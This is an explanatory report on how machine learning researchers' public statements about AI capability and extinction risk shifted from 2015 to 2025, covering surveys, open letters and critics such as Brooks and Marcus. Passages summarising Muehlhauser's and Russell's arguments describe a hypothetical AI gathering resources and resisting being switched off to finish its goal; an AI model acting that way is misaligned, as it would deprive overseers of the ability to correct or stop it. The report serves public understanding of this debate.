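# How machine learning researchers' public messaging about AI capability and danger changed, 2015 to 2025

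## What a change in public messaging is and how it can be measured

Between 2015 and 2025, the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) went from mostly reassuring the public about the technology to disagreeing publicly over whether it might cause human extinction. In early 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared working on preventing evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

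The two remarks cannot show that anybody changed their mind, because they come from different people, eight years apart, and are about slightly different things. Ng, who did not sign, thought that work on the problem would not be productive yet, while the signatories thought that the problem deserved priority.

### The terms

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most current AI, including chatbots, is based on it.

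Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but definitions vary. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it more strictly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Varying definitions make opinion surveys harder to interpret. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers whether they agreed that AGI is inevitable, without defining the term. The 51% who agreed may have had different things in mind. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

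Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Both terms mean different things to different groups. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that people who study present harms, such as biased hiring software, may use "existential" for a threat to one person or community. Some of them also dislike "misalignment" as a polite name for discrimination. Two researchers can therefore both call AI an existential risk in public and disagree about nearly everything else.

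Hype is harder to define. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among researchers, applies the term to any claim about performance, story about capability or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Theoretical support here means a derivation from statistics or mathematics. This definition works for claims about existing systems, such as the claim that a chatbot understands language. Taken literally, it would also count almost every forecast as hype, since nobody can derive from a theorem when AGI will arrive or that it is centuries away. A looser definition fits the public argument better: hype is any claim about AI, hopeful or fearful, that goes beyond the evidence for it.

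### Who counts as a researcher

In this report, a machine learning researcher is someone who has published technical work in the field, at a university or a company. Survey teams need a stricter definition, so they use lists of authors. The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) was sent to people with papers at two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), used about 21,800 names from one year's papers at six leading venues. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 authors in four years of papers from a preprint server, where anyone in the field can post work before review. That list included scientists who apply AI in other disciplines and social scientists who study it. A claim about what "most AI researchers think" can refer to any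 of these populations.

The count should also exclude executives such as Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who has founded and funded several AI ventures. It should exclude academics from other fields too, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Their opinions may be right, but they are poor evidence of what people with technical knowledge of the field believed, and the executives had companies to promote. Counting Musk and Hawking as researchers would also make the field look alarmed in 2015 and hide much of the change, because both were already warning of catastrophe when Ng gave his interview.

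Some people fall into both groups. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were researchers before they ran frontier companies, which build the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety lists both as "AI Scientists" and puts Altman under "Other Notable Figures". That seems about right, as long as readers also keep in mind where the two men work.

Journalists have often been less careful. DW's headline *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) credits the statement to executives, although the first two signatories listed are professors and the article's first sentence mentions researchers first. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* found a similar habit earlier, in eight months of reporting by six British outlets. A third of the articles relied on industry sources,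 mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice as many as relied on academics, and 12% of all the articles mentioned Musk.

### Three kinds of record

Op-eds and interviews come with a name, a date and exact words. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) reposted Ng's interview, including his line about overpopulation on Mars, on 27 February 2015. Fortune (2016) reports that he used the line again at a San Francisco conference a year later, so it was a settled position. In the same interview, Ng allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years and added "I don't know", a hedge that the Mars line leaves out.

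This kind of record shows only what prominent people chose to tell the reporters who called them, and news coverage is concentrated on a few people. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted news mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned people received 76.9% of all mentions in the British group and 70% in the American one, while more than half of each group received none. Industry ties predicted mentions, but citations by other scientists did not. The 16% of scholars with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions. It is unclear whether the ties led to the coverage or the reverse, since companies promote their scientists to the press but also hire people who are already famous.

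Signed statements show what a larger number of people would put their names to. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction risk confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. But nobody counts the people who read a statement and decline to sign, so signatures give a minimum number of supporters, not the share of people who agree. Bristow and colleagues put the signatories of the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models at over 30,000, but anyone could sign that letter. People who agree on little else can also sign the same short text. The extinction statement gives no probability or date, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it alongside one who puts it at 50%.

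The organisers of the 2023 statement wanted to influence public discussion, not to take a poll. In their preamble they write that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. An opinion is common knowledge when each person knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. In the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can express without seeming outlandish. If such a campaign succeeds, signing becomes easier, so later statements could attract more names even if private opinion had not changed.

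Anonymous surveys come closer to private belief, because respondents have no audience to please, and they also reach people whom reporters don't call. But the results can be distorted if people who answer differ from those who don't, which is called non-response bias. In 2016 the survey team left the topic out of the invitation, promised confidentiality, and compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen people who had not replied. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country. This is some evidence against non-response bias, but people with similar careers can hold opposite opinions about extinction, and the response rate was only 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023.

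The other weakness of surveys is that answers depend on how questions are worded. The ESPAI team cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. A milder version of the problem arises when comparing surveys. In ESPAI's 2023 round, a majority put at least a 5% chance on extinction or something comparably bad, whereas only about 3% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. These results are compatible, since a researcher could put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about something else. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views. The objection has some merit, but asking for a single greatest worry also hides how likely researchers think the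 worst case is.

### Four ways a field's message can change

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 think AI might cause human extinction, and 50 of those say so in public. Some years later, a newspaper reader sees four times as many warnings from researchers as before.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 think AI is dangerous and 50 say so publicly, and that public warnings then become four times as common. Opinion may have changed, so that 800 researchers now hold the view and one in four of them still speaks up. Or opinion may be the same, and all of the original 200 now say what they think. The field's membership may also have changed. If the field has quadrupled in size with the same mix of opinions, there are four times as many public warners, but they are still one researcher in twenty. If worried newcomers have replaced relaxed veterans, the share rises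 even though nobody has changed their mind. Finally, the same 50 people may be saying the same things while newspapers quote them four times as often.

These possibilities would need different explanations. Surprising advances in AI would mainly change what researchers believe, while pressure from employers or a belief that colleagues would scoff would mainly change what they are willing to say publicly.

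| What changed | What would point to it | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Minds | The same people give different anonymous answers some years apart | A reworded question |
| Willingness to speak | Anonymous opinion stays level while public warnings multiply, or old private answers match new public ones | A speaker's later claim to have worried all along |
| Membership | Newcomers differ from veterans, and the veterans have not moved | A survey team that draws names from different conferences |
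| Press selection | Researchers say what they always said, and reporters quote different ones | A change of mind by a few people whom reporters already quoted constantly |

The clearest way to test whether people have changed their minds is to survey the same people again. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents to a 2016 survey, and they reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the earlier answers. The question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which the group saw an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, although with only 49 people the shift could easily be chance.

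A fresh sample of authors forecast 2060, close to the 2058 forecast by the whole 2016 group, but Zhang and colleagues had given the newcomers an easier target: machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier target should bring an earlier date, so the similar forecasts might conceal some movement toward later dates among newcomers as well. The design is the right one for separating changes in researchers' views from changes in who belongs to the group. However, the fieldwork ended in March 2020, so it can't show how researchers responded to ChatGPT or the public warnings of 2023.

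To study researchers' willingness to speak, it is useful to compare what they believe with what they think their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text and speech, about both. Respondents gave their own view on each statement and then guessed what share of the field agreed, in bands of 20 percentage points. If most people guess badly, many may have kept quiet because they thought they were alone. A bad guess does not prove that anyone kept quiet, so testing this still requires comparing the anonymous answers with researchers' public statements.

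Changes in the field's membership are easy to confuse with changes in who receives the survey. ESPAI expanded from two conferences in 2022 to six venues in 2023, with more than three times as many recipients. The team looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The extra venues are therefore unlikely to explain any difference between the rounds. This check does not rule out an effect from turnover within the two conferences, where an influx of first-time authors could shift the average even if no one else changed their views.

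Evidence on press selection is the thinnest, because measuring change would take a count of the same outlets, by the same method, over the whole period, and existing studies each cover only part of it. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, analysed ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024 and found scientists and businesspeople in nearly equal numbers, whereas the earlier British study had found industry well ahead of academia. The two studies differ in country and method, so they can't establish a trend. Lüders and colleagues also sorted speakers by what they knew, and found that practical experience of building AI was more common than scientific knowledge of how it works. Readers therefore still got too little independent assessment, despite the nearly equal numbers.

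The Reuters Institute found that twelve of the 300 scholars it studied accounted for 64.1% of all mentions, and two of those twelve were philosophers. This concentration makes it hard to tell whether a change in press coverage comes from researchers changing their minds or from the press choosing different people to mention. If three or four people in such a group changed their minds, the field would sound very different to a newspaper reader, but an anonymous survey of several thousand authors would barely change.

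## 2014 to 2016: reassurance from leading researchers and the first open letters

In May 2014 The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a short article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Prompted by a new Johnny Depp film, they argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a very serious mistake. They wrote that no physical law rules out arrangements of matter that compute better than human brains, and that machines cleverer than their designers could keep improving themselves. They said the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was seriously researching the problem.

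Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the case at book length a few months later. It became a bestseller, with endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates, according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. The most quoted remarks came from Musk, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and Hawking, who said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), a discussion paper for policymakers, still opened with both remarks six years later.

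Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, summarised the less lurid argument behind the headlines in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014. In his summary, people may eventually build a system that plans and acts in pursuit of a goal, but they will struggle to give it a goal that matches human values, because those values are hard to define. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if somebody switches the machine off. A capable system would therefore have reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and human extinction would be a side effect. None of this requires the machine to be conscious or malicious, or to arrive soon. Muehlhauser added that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than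 most AI scientists did, but wanted work to start early because they thought the preparation might take several decades.

Most of the famous people issuing warnings had made their names outside AI. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed their statements from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls them "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field whose knowledge of AI is questionable. AI experts were largely absent from these debates, and Galanos recommends that policymakers bring them in. This is a fair complaint about who got heard but a weaker objection to the argument itself, since Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook and the idea of self-improving machines came from I. J. Good, a computing pioneer who had worked with Alan Turing.

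### What the researchers replied

Several leading researchers responded between late 2014 and 2016, mostly to say that human-level AI was too far off to worry about. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, told readers to "relax" in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub in November 2014. *Some AI items*, a blog post from December 2014, reproduces his main technical point. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on data, had taught machines to recognise cats and to detect when a jet engine part was about to fail, but Brooks thought that this was only one part of intelligence and that faster chips would not supply the rest.

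Andrew Ng had better evidence for the same conclusion. In his February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, which Splinter now hosts, he pointed out that translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Unlike the line about Mars, this reason for his forecast could be tested against later progress.

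In interviews with KDnuggets and IEEE, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, called the singularity, the point at which machines would improve themselves beyond human understanding, "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Scott Alexander (2015) quotes the line in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, along with a remark in which LeCun cites Yoshua Bengio's view that there was "quite a bit of time". A researcher who entered the field in those years later recalled that Geoffrey Hinton also played down the danger.

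Another reply was that intelligence does not give a machine a will of its own. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that the popular dystopia "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Ramez Naam's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). Ng told the online magazine Backchannel on 2 February 2015 that software was becoming more intelligent, but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient (Garling, *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, 2015). Michael Littman of Brown University called it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up suddenly and turn on people.

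These replies are effective against Musk's warning about a demon but largely fail to address Bostrom's argument. Muehlhauser had already written that the machine probably wouldn't "wake up", and that the idea treats AI too much like a person. In his account, people give the machine both its goal and its autonomy, because a system that carries out plans unaided is useful. Etzioni was right that autonomy is separate from intelligence and that designers could leave it out. Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, thought designers would leave it out because nobody wants a self-driving car with opinions about where to go, but a car without those opinions still has the autonomy to drive itself.

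Some researchers made a narrower point about motives. *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, by alfredmacdonald, quotes an AI expert who argued, perhaps somewhat later than this period, that people want to survive and dominate because they evolved as social animals, whereas AI systems have no such history and their designers would try to keep such urges out of them. The expert is probably right about urges, but Russell, as quoted by Muehlhauser, argued that a capable system would try to survive and gather resources simply because both would help it finish the job people had given it. A system with no desire for power could therefore still have a reason to acquire it.

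The remaining objection was that alarm does harm. LeCun had complained on Google+ in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", referring to the funding cuts that followed earlier disappointments. The expert quoted by alfredmacdonald feared that people with no real knowledge of AI would have it regulated because of "comic-book fantasies". Ng told Backchannel that talk of killer robots distracted governments and businesses from the threat to jobs, such as those of 3.5 million American truck drivers. He was still warning about jobs in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

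Such objections concern the effects of talking about a danger, so they could be sound even if the danger were real. They would also give a privately worried researcher a reason to keep quiet. There is no sign that Ng was keeping worries to himself, and LeCun stated his reservations openly.

### The letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on 11 January 2015, a few weeks before Ng's interviews. According to CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, the letter followed a private conference that FLI had organised with the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign. The total number of signatories later passed 8,000.

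The letter, which FLI hosts as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mildly worded. The signatories say that AI is progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including the end of disease and poverty. They recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document gives examples of such research, in fields from economics and law to computer security. The phrase "potential pitfalls" is the closest the letter comes to a warning. The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it, and it does not propose slowing or restricting anyone's work.

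LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni all signed the letter, as did Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. Ng and Brooks are not on FLI's list of prominent signatories. The four researchers thought in 2015 that research on AI safety was worth expanding, but they did not necessarily share Bostrom's fears. Etzioni told GeekWire in 2016 that the idea of AI taking over "just has no foundation". This did not contradict the letter's call for robust and beneficial AI, which also covers self-driving cars that brake reliably. The four researchers' support for safety research is a better starting point than Ng's remark about Mars for measuring how far Hinton and Bengio later moved.

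Some of the press coverage was more alarming than the letter itself. CIO reported, in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, that the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". A newspaper reader could easily have concluded that researchers were frightened in January and scornful in February, though many had said nothing new in either month.

Funding also increased greatly after the letter. Musk gave FLI $10 million to distribute as research grants, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organisations already working on the subject, each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

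### Alexander's list of concerned researchers

In a May 2015 post, Naam contrasted the fears of Musk, Hawking and Gates with the views of "actual AI researchers", quoting only Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied the same month, objecting that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics. He compiled a list of prominent researchers who disagreed with the sceptics, which named ten living people, plus Turing and Good.

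Several researchers had been blunt about the risks. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), said there was a significant chance of human-level AI within his audience's lifetimes and that such systems "will not be under our control". David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves and called this "incredibly dangerous". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that.

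Alexander's list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried, but it can't show how common worry was, because he chose people for their opinions. He also included people with strong views about either extreme risk or a near-term singularity, so the list has Hans Moravec, formerly of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, even though he welcomed the prospect of robots as humanity's heirs.

Russell, who had been raising the risks of AI with colleagues, reported that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. If he was right, some of the researchers who seemed calm in 2015 were keeping their concern to themselves. But Russell was an advocate reporting private conversations, and he gave no names or numbers.

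Alexander's larger claim was that the two camps barely disagreed. In his reading, the sceptics said that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and the worried agreed. He thought both sides also wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work and nobody to panic. His quotations supported this. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far away, researchers should "design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the press often quoted as a voice of calm, thought the stakes high enough to justify work on even a small chance of disaster.

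The claim roughly holds for LeCun and Horvitz. LeCun sounds less supportive in a forum summary of one of his talks, in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"). According to the summary, he thought people should discuss the issue but not act yet, partly because the public already overestimated the risk. The claim does not hold for Ng, who said that work on the problem would be unproductive, which directly contradicts the idea that a few bright people should start.

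Alexander conceded that serious differences remained over how soon to act. He thought these depended mostly on whether AI would improve gradually, leaving time to respond, or so abruptly that only preparation done beforehand would help. This was a large disagreement, but it mattered little in 2015, when the practical question was whether to fund some research, which worried and relaxed researchers could both support. FLI quickly publicised the more optimistic reading. On its website, Krakovna (2015) wrote in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* that researchers agreed "that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". This was not an independent endorsement, since Alexander had thanked people from MIRI and FLI for their help with his post.

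### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Quotations could not settle what most researchers thought, so both sides turned to surveys. The main one available was by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom himself. In 2012 and 2013, they had put four questions about AI to several groups of experts, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the full results. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that could match a typical person in most professions. Later surveys set a harder target, requiring machines to beat human workers at every task.

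The respondents came from two sets of conferences, a Greek professional association and a list of the 100 most cited living AI authors.

| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance of HLMI | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Of which existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
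| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The probabilities of bad outcomes assume that somebody eventually builds HLMI. Respondents also gave a median 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty years. The most cited authors gave lower estimates of 5% and 50%.

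Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts put the probability of a bad outcome at 31%, but that average depends heavily on who answered. Two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, whose members had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and the people at the AGI conferences were by definition committed to building general AI. The two technical groups put the probability at about 20%. The group of most cited authors is the most useful for this report, but it contains only 29 people.

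Non-response is also a serious problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the survey a "biased questionnaire" and a waste of time. To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by personal email and got three more replies. They found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three replies are too few to reliably show a difference.

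Even with those discounts, the survey is strong evidence that some researchers within the field were concerned. The most cited authors gave an average probability of 40% to an "on balance good" outcome, the highest for any outcome, but they also gave 8% to existential catastrophe. Researchers were already divided in the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from that time of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

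### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Etzioni thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong experts, so he polled a more select group. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. Fellowship usually reflects a decade or more of significant work. The only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*).

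Eighty fellows replied, or 41% of those asked. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25%) chose never.

MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article about the poll on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he combined the last two groups and counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him. The magazine later softened the headline to say that most experts thought AI was less of a threat than readers might think.

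Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI "is inevitable", a figure they got by adding the middle two groups instead. The 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years" make up most of both totals, so each headline depends on how one interprets their answer. The alternative headline is also too strong, since a person can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable, but Dafoe and Russell offered it only to show that the same numbers could be used for very different headlines.

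Dafoe and Russell's main objection was that Etzioni had not asked about danger. The date when someone expects superintelligence is weak evidence of how concerned they are, because concern also depends on how likely the outcome is to be bad and how long it would take to prepare. Suppose two fellows both expect superintelligence in 2060. One thinks it will be harmless. The other sees a one in five chance of catastrophe and thinks that making it safe will take forty years of research, so they ought to be worried already. Both would have given the same answer to the poll. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unconcerned. Etzioni would have counted Bostrom the same way, since Bostrom had written that he thought the survey medians were too early. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades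 off.

The poll was a crude measure even of when the fellows expected superintelligence. BioEdge reports that one fellow expected it to take "centuries most likely". The poll put that answer in the same category as a forecast of 2045. The fellows also had to pick a single period, so someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have chosen a later period.

The results also did not conflict much with the survey Etzioni was attacking. The most cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and expected superintelligence some time later. People with those views, asked in 2016, should mostly have answered "more than 25 years". The 25% who said "never" are harder to compare, because Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence only on the assumption that HLMI already existed.

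Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the top-cited respondents to Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. They did not mention that only 29 top-cited researchers had responded. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is coming, but not how often such experts are wrong, since many dismissals must have been forgotten because they were correct.

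Etzioni did have a point about urgency. If superintelligence is centuries away, research on controlling it may be wasted, as Ng said, and a newspaper reader in 2016 could well have thought it was closer than most AAAI fellows did. His poll was decent evidence of the fellows' views on timing, even though 113 of the 193 did not answer, but it did not support the headline.

In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the value of his data and agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. He also told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a horizon of 50 to 100 years or more, but not an urgent one.

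## 2016 to 2019: objections to hype and the first disputes inside the field

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many specialists had expected that to take another decade. Companies were already spending billions of dollars on people who knew deep learning, and some reporters wrote as if machines would soon master the rest of intelligence. In a Facebook post that month, LeCun rejected the idea that true AI needed no further breakthroughs. He said machines still couldn't learn as animals do, mostly by observation, without labels or rewards.

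Over the next three years, many researchers focused their public messaging on similar corrections. They remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders abandoned the field, and they saw outsiders drawing conclusions from bad forecasts. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, recalls people who feared that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear and others who expected a human settlement on Mars. Most of this criticism targeted companies, reporters and sometimes colleagues, and had little to do with Bostrom.

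### Three critics and their predictions

Brooks's essay "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions" appeared in MIT Technology Review in October 2017. Its most useful point is that people confuse performance with competence. If a person labels a photograph "people playing frisbee in a park", we can assume they also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. In 2017 a program could produce the label without knowing any of this, so people who judged it by the label overrated it. Brooks also criticised people who imagine future AI as magic, with no limits, because nobody can refute claims about magic. He thought superintelligence would not arrive suddenly in an otherwise unchanged world, because people would already have adapted to many less capable machines. The seventh error on his list is underestimating how long people take to adopt a technology after its first demonstration,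 and Brooks (2018) took this as the starting point for *My Dated Predictions*.

Unusually, Brooks then put dates on his own forecasts and promised to score them every year until 2050. The table draws on his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Forecast of January 2018 | Date given | Position by mid-2026 |
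|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning, based on papers already published | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, since 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo appears to offer this, with remote staff who can advise the cars |
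| A robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | In use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into repeated patterns | In use by 2025 | Fluent chatbots, whose memory Brooks considers inadequate |

Brooks's predictions about robots were very accurate, though he now thinks they were too optimistic. He is more generous in crediting himself for predicting the "next big thing". He had expected the popular press to be declaring the era of deep learning over by 2020, but large language models are deep learning, as his own scorecard explains, so he was right about the date but wrong about the direction. He also claims accuracy on driverless taxis because people still help the cars. That does differ from what companies promised, though passengers may not notice. "Not before" forecasts also favor a pessimist,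 since they fail only if something arrives early. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). It had not arrived two years later, when he described massive investment and the craziest hype he had seen in fifty years.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made a more technical case in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), which lists ten weaknesses. He traces many of them to one problem, that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on others. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy a number written in binary, showing them only even numbers. They could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14. The last binary digit had always been zero in training, and the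 networks had not learned the rule "copy each digit".

Marcus thought that modern networks had the same fault. He cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which adding a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test cut the average accuracy of sixteen models from 75% to 36%. He concluded that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and would need other methods to reach human-level flexibility. He also worried that exaggerated promises could lead to an AI winter, and criticized Ng, who had mocked fears about the distant future, for promising that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Marcus thought apocalyptic fears still belonged to science fiction.

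Marcus's critique described the systems of 2018 accurately but did badly as a forecast. He wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but ordinary chatbots now answer these easily. He called open-ended language understanding a square peg in a round hole for deep learning, which went on to make its most visible progress in language. His call for additional methods is harder to judge, because companies now connect language models to search engines and programs that run code, and both he and his critics can count that as support. His complaint that deep learning's answers can't be fully trusted has held up better. In 2026, Brooks was still describing lawyers' briefs with invented precedents.

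Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher and statistician at Berkeley, objected to the label "AI". His essay "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" (2018) begins with an ultrasound scan of his unborn child that showed white spots, which a geneticist treated as a sign of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the statistics behind this came from an older study with a lower-resolution machine, so the spots might have been noise that the newer machine picked up. He estimated that many couples were getting the same bad advice every day. He argued that fixing such errors takes an engineering discipline for decisions based on data, and that talk of imitating human intelligence distracts from building one.

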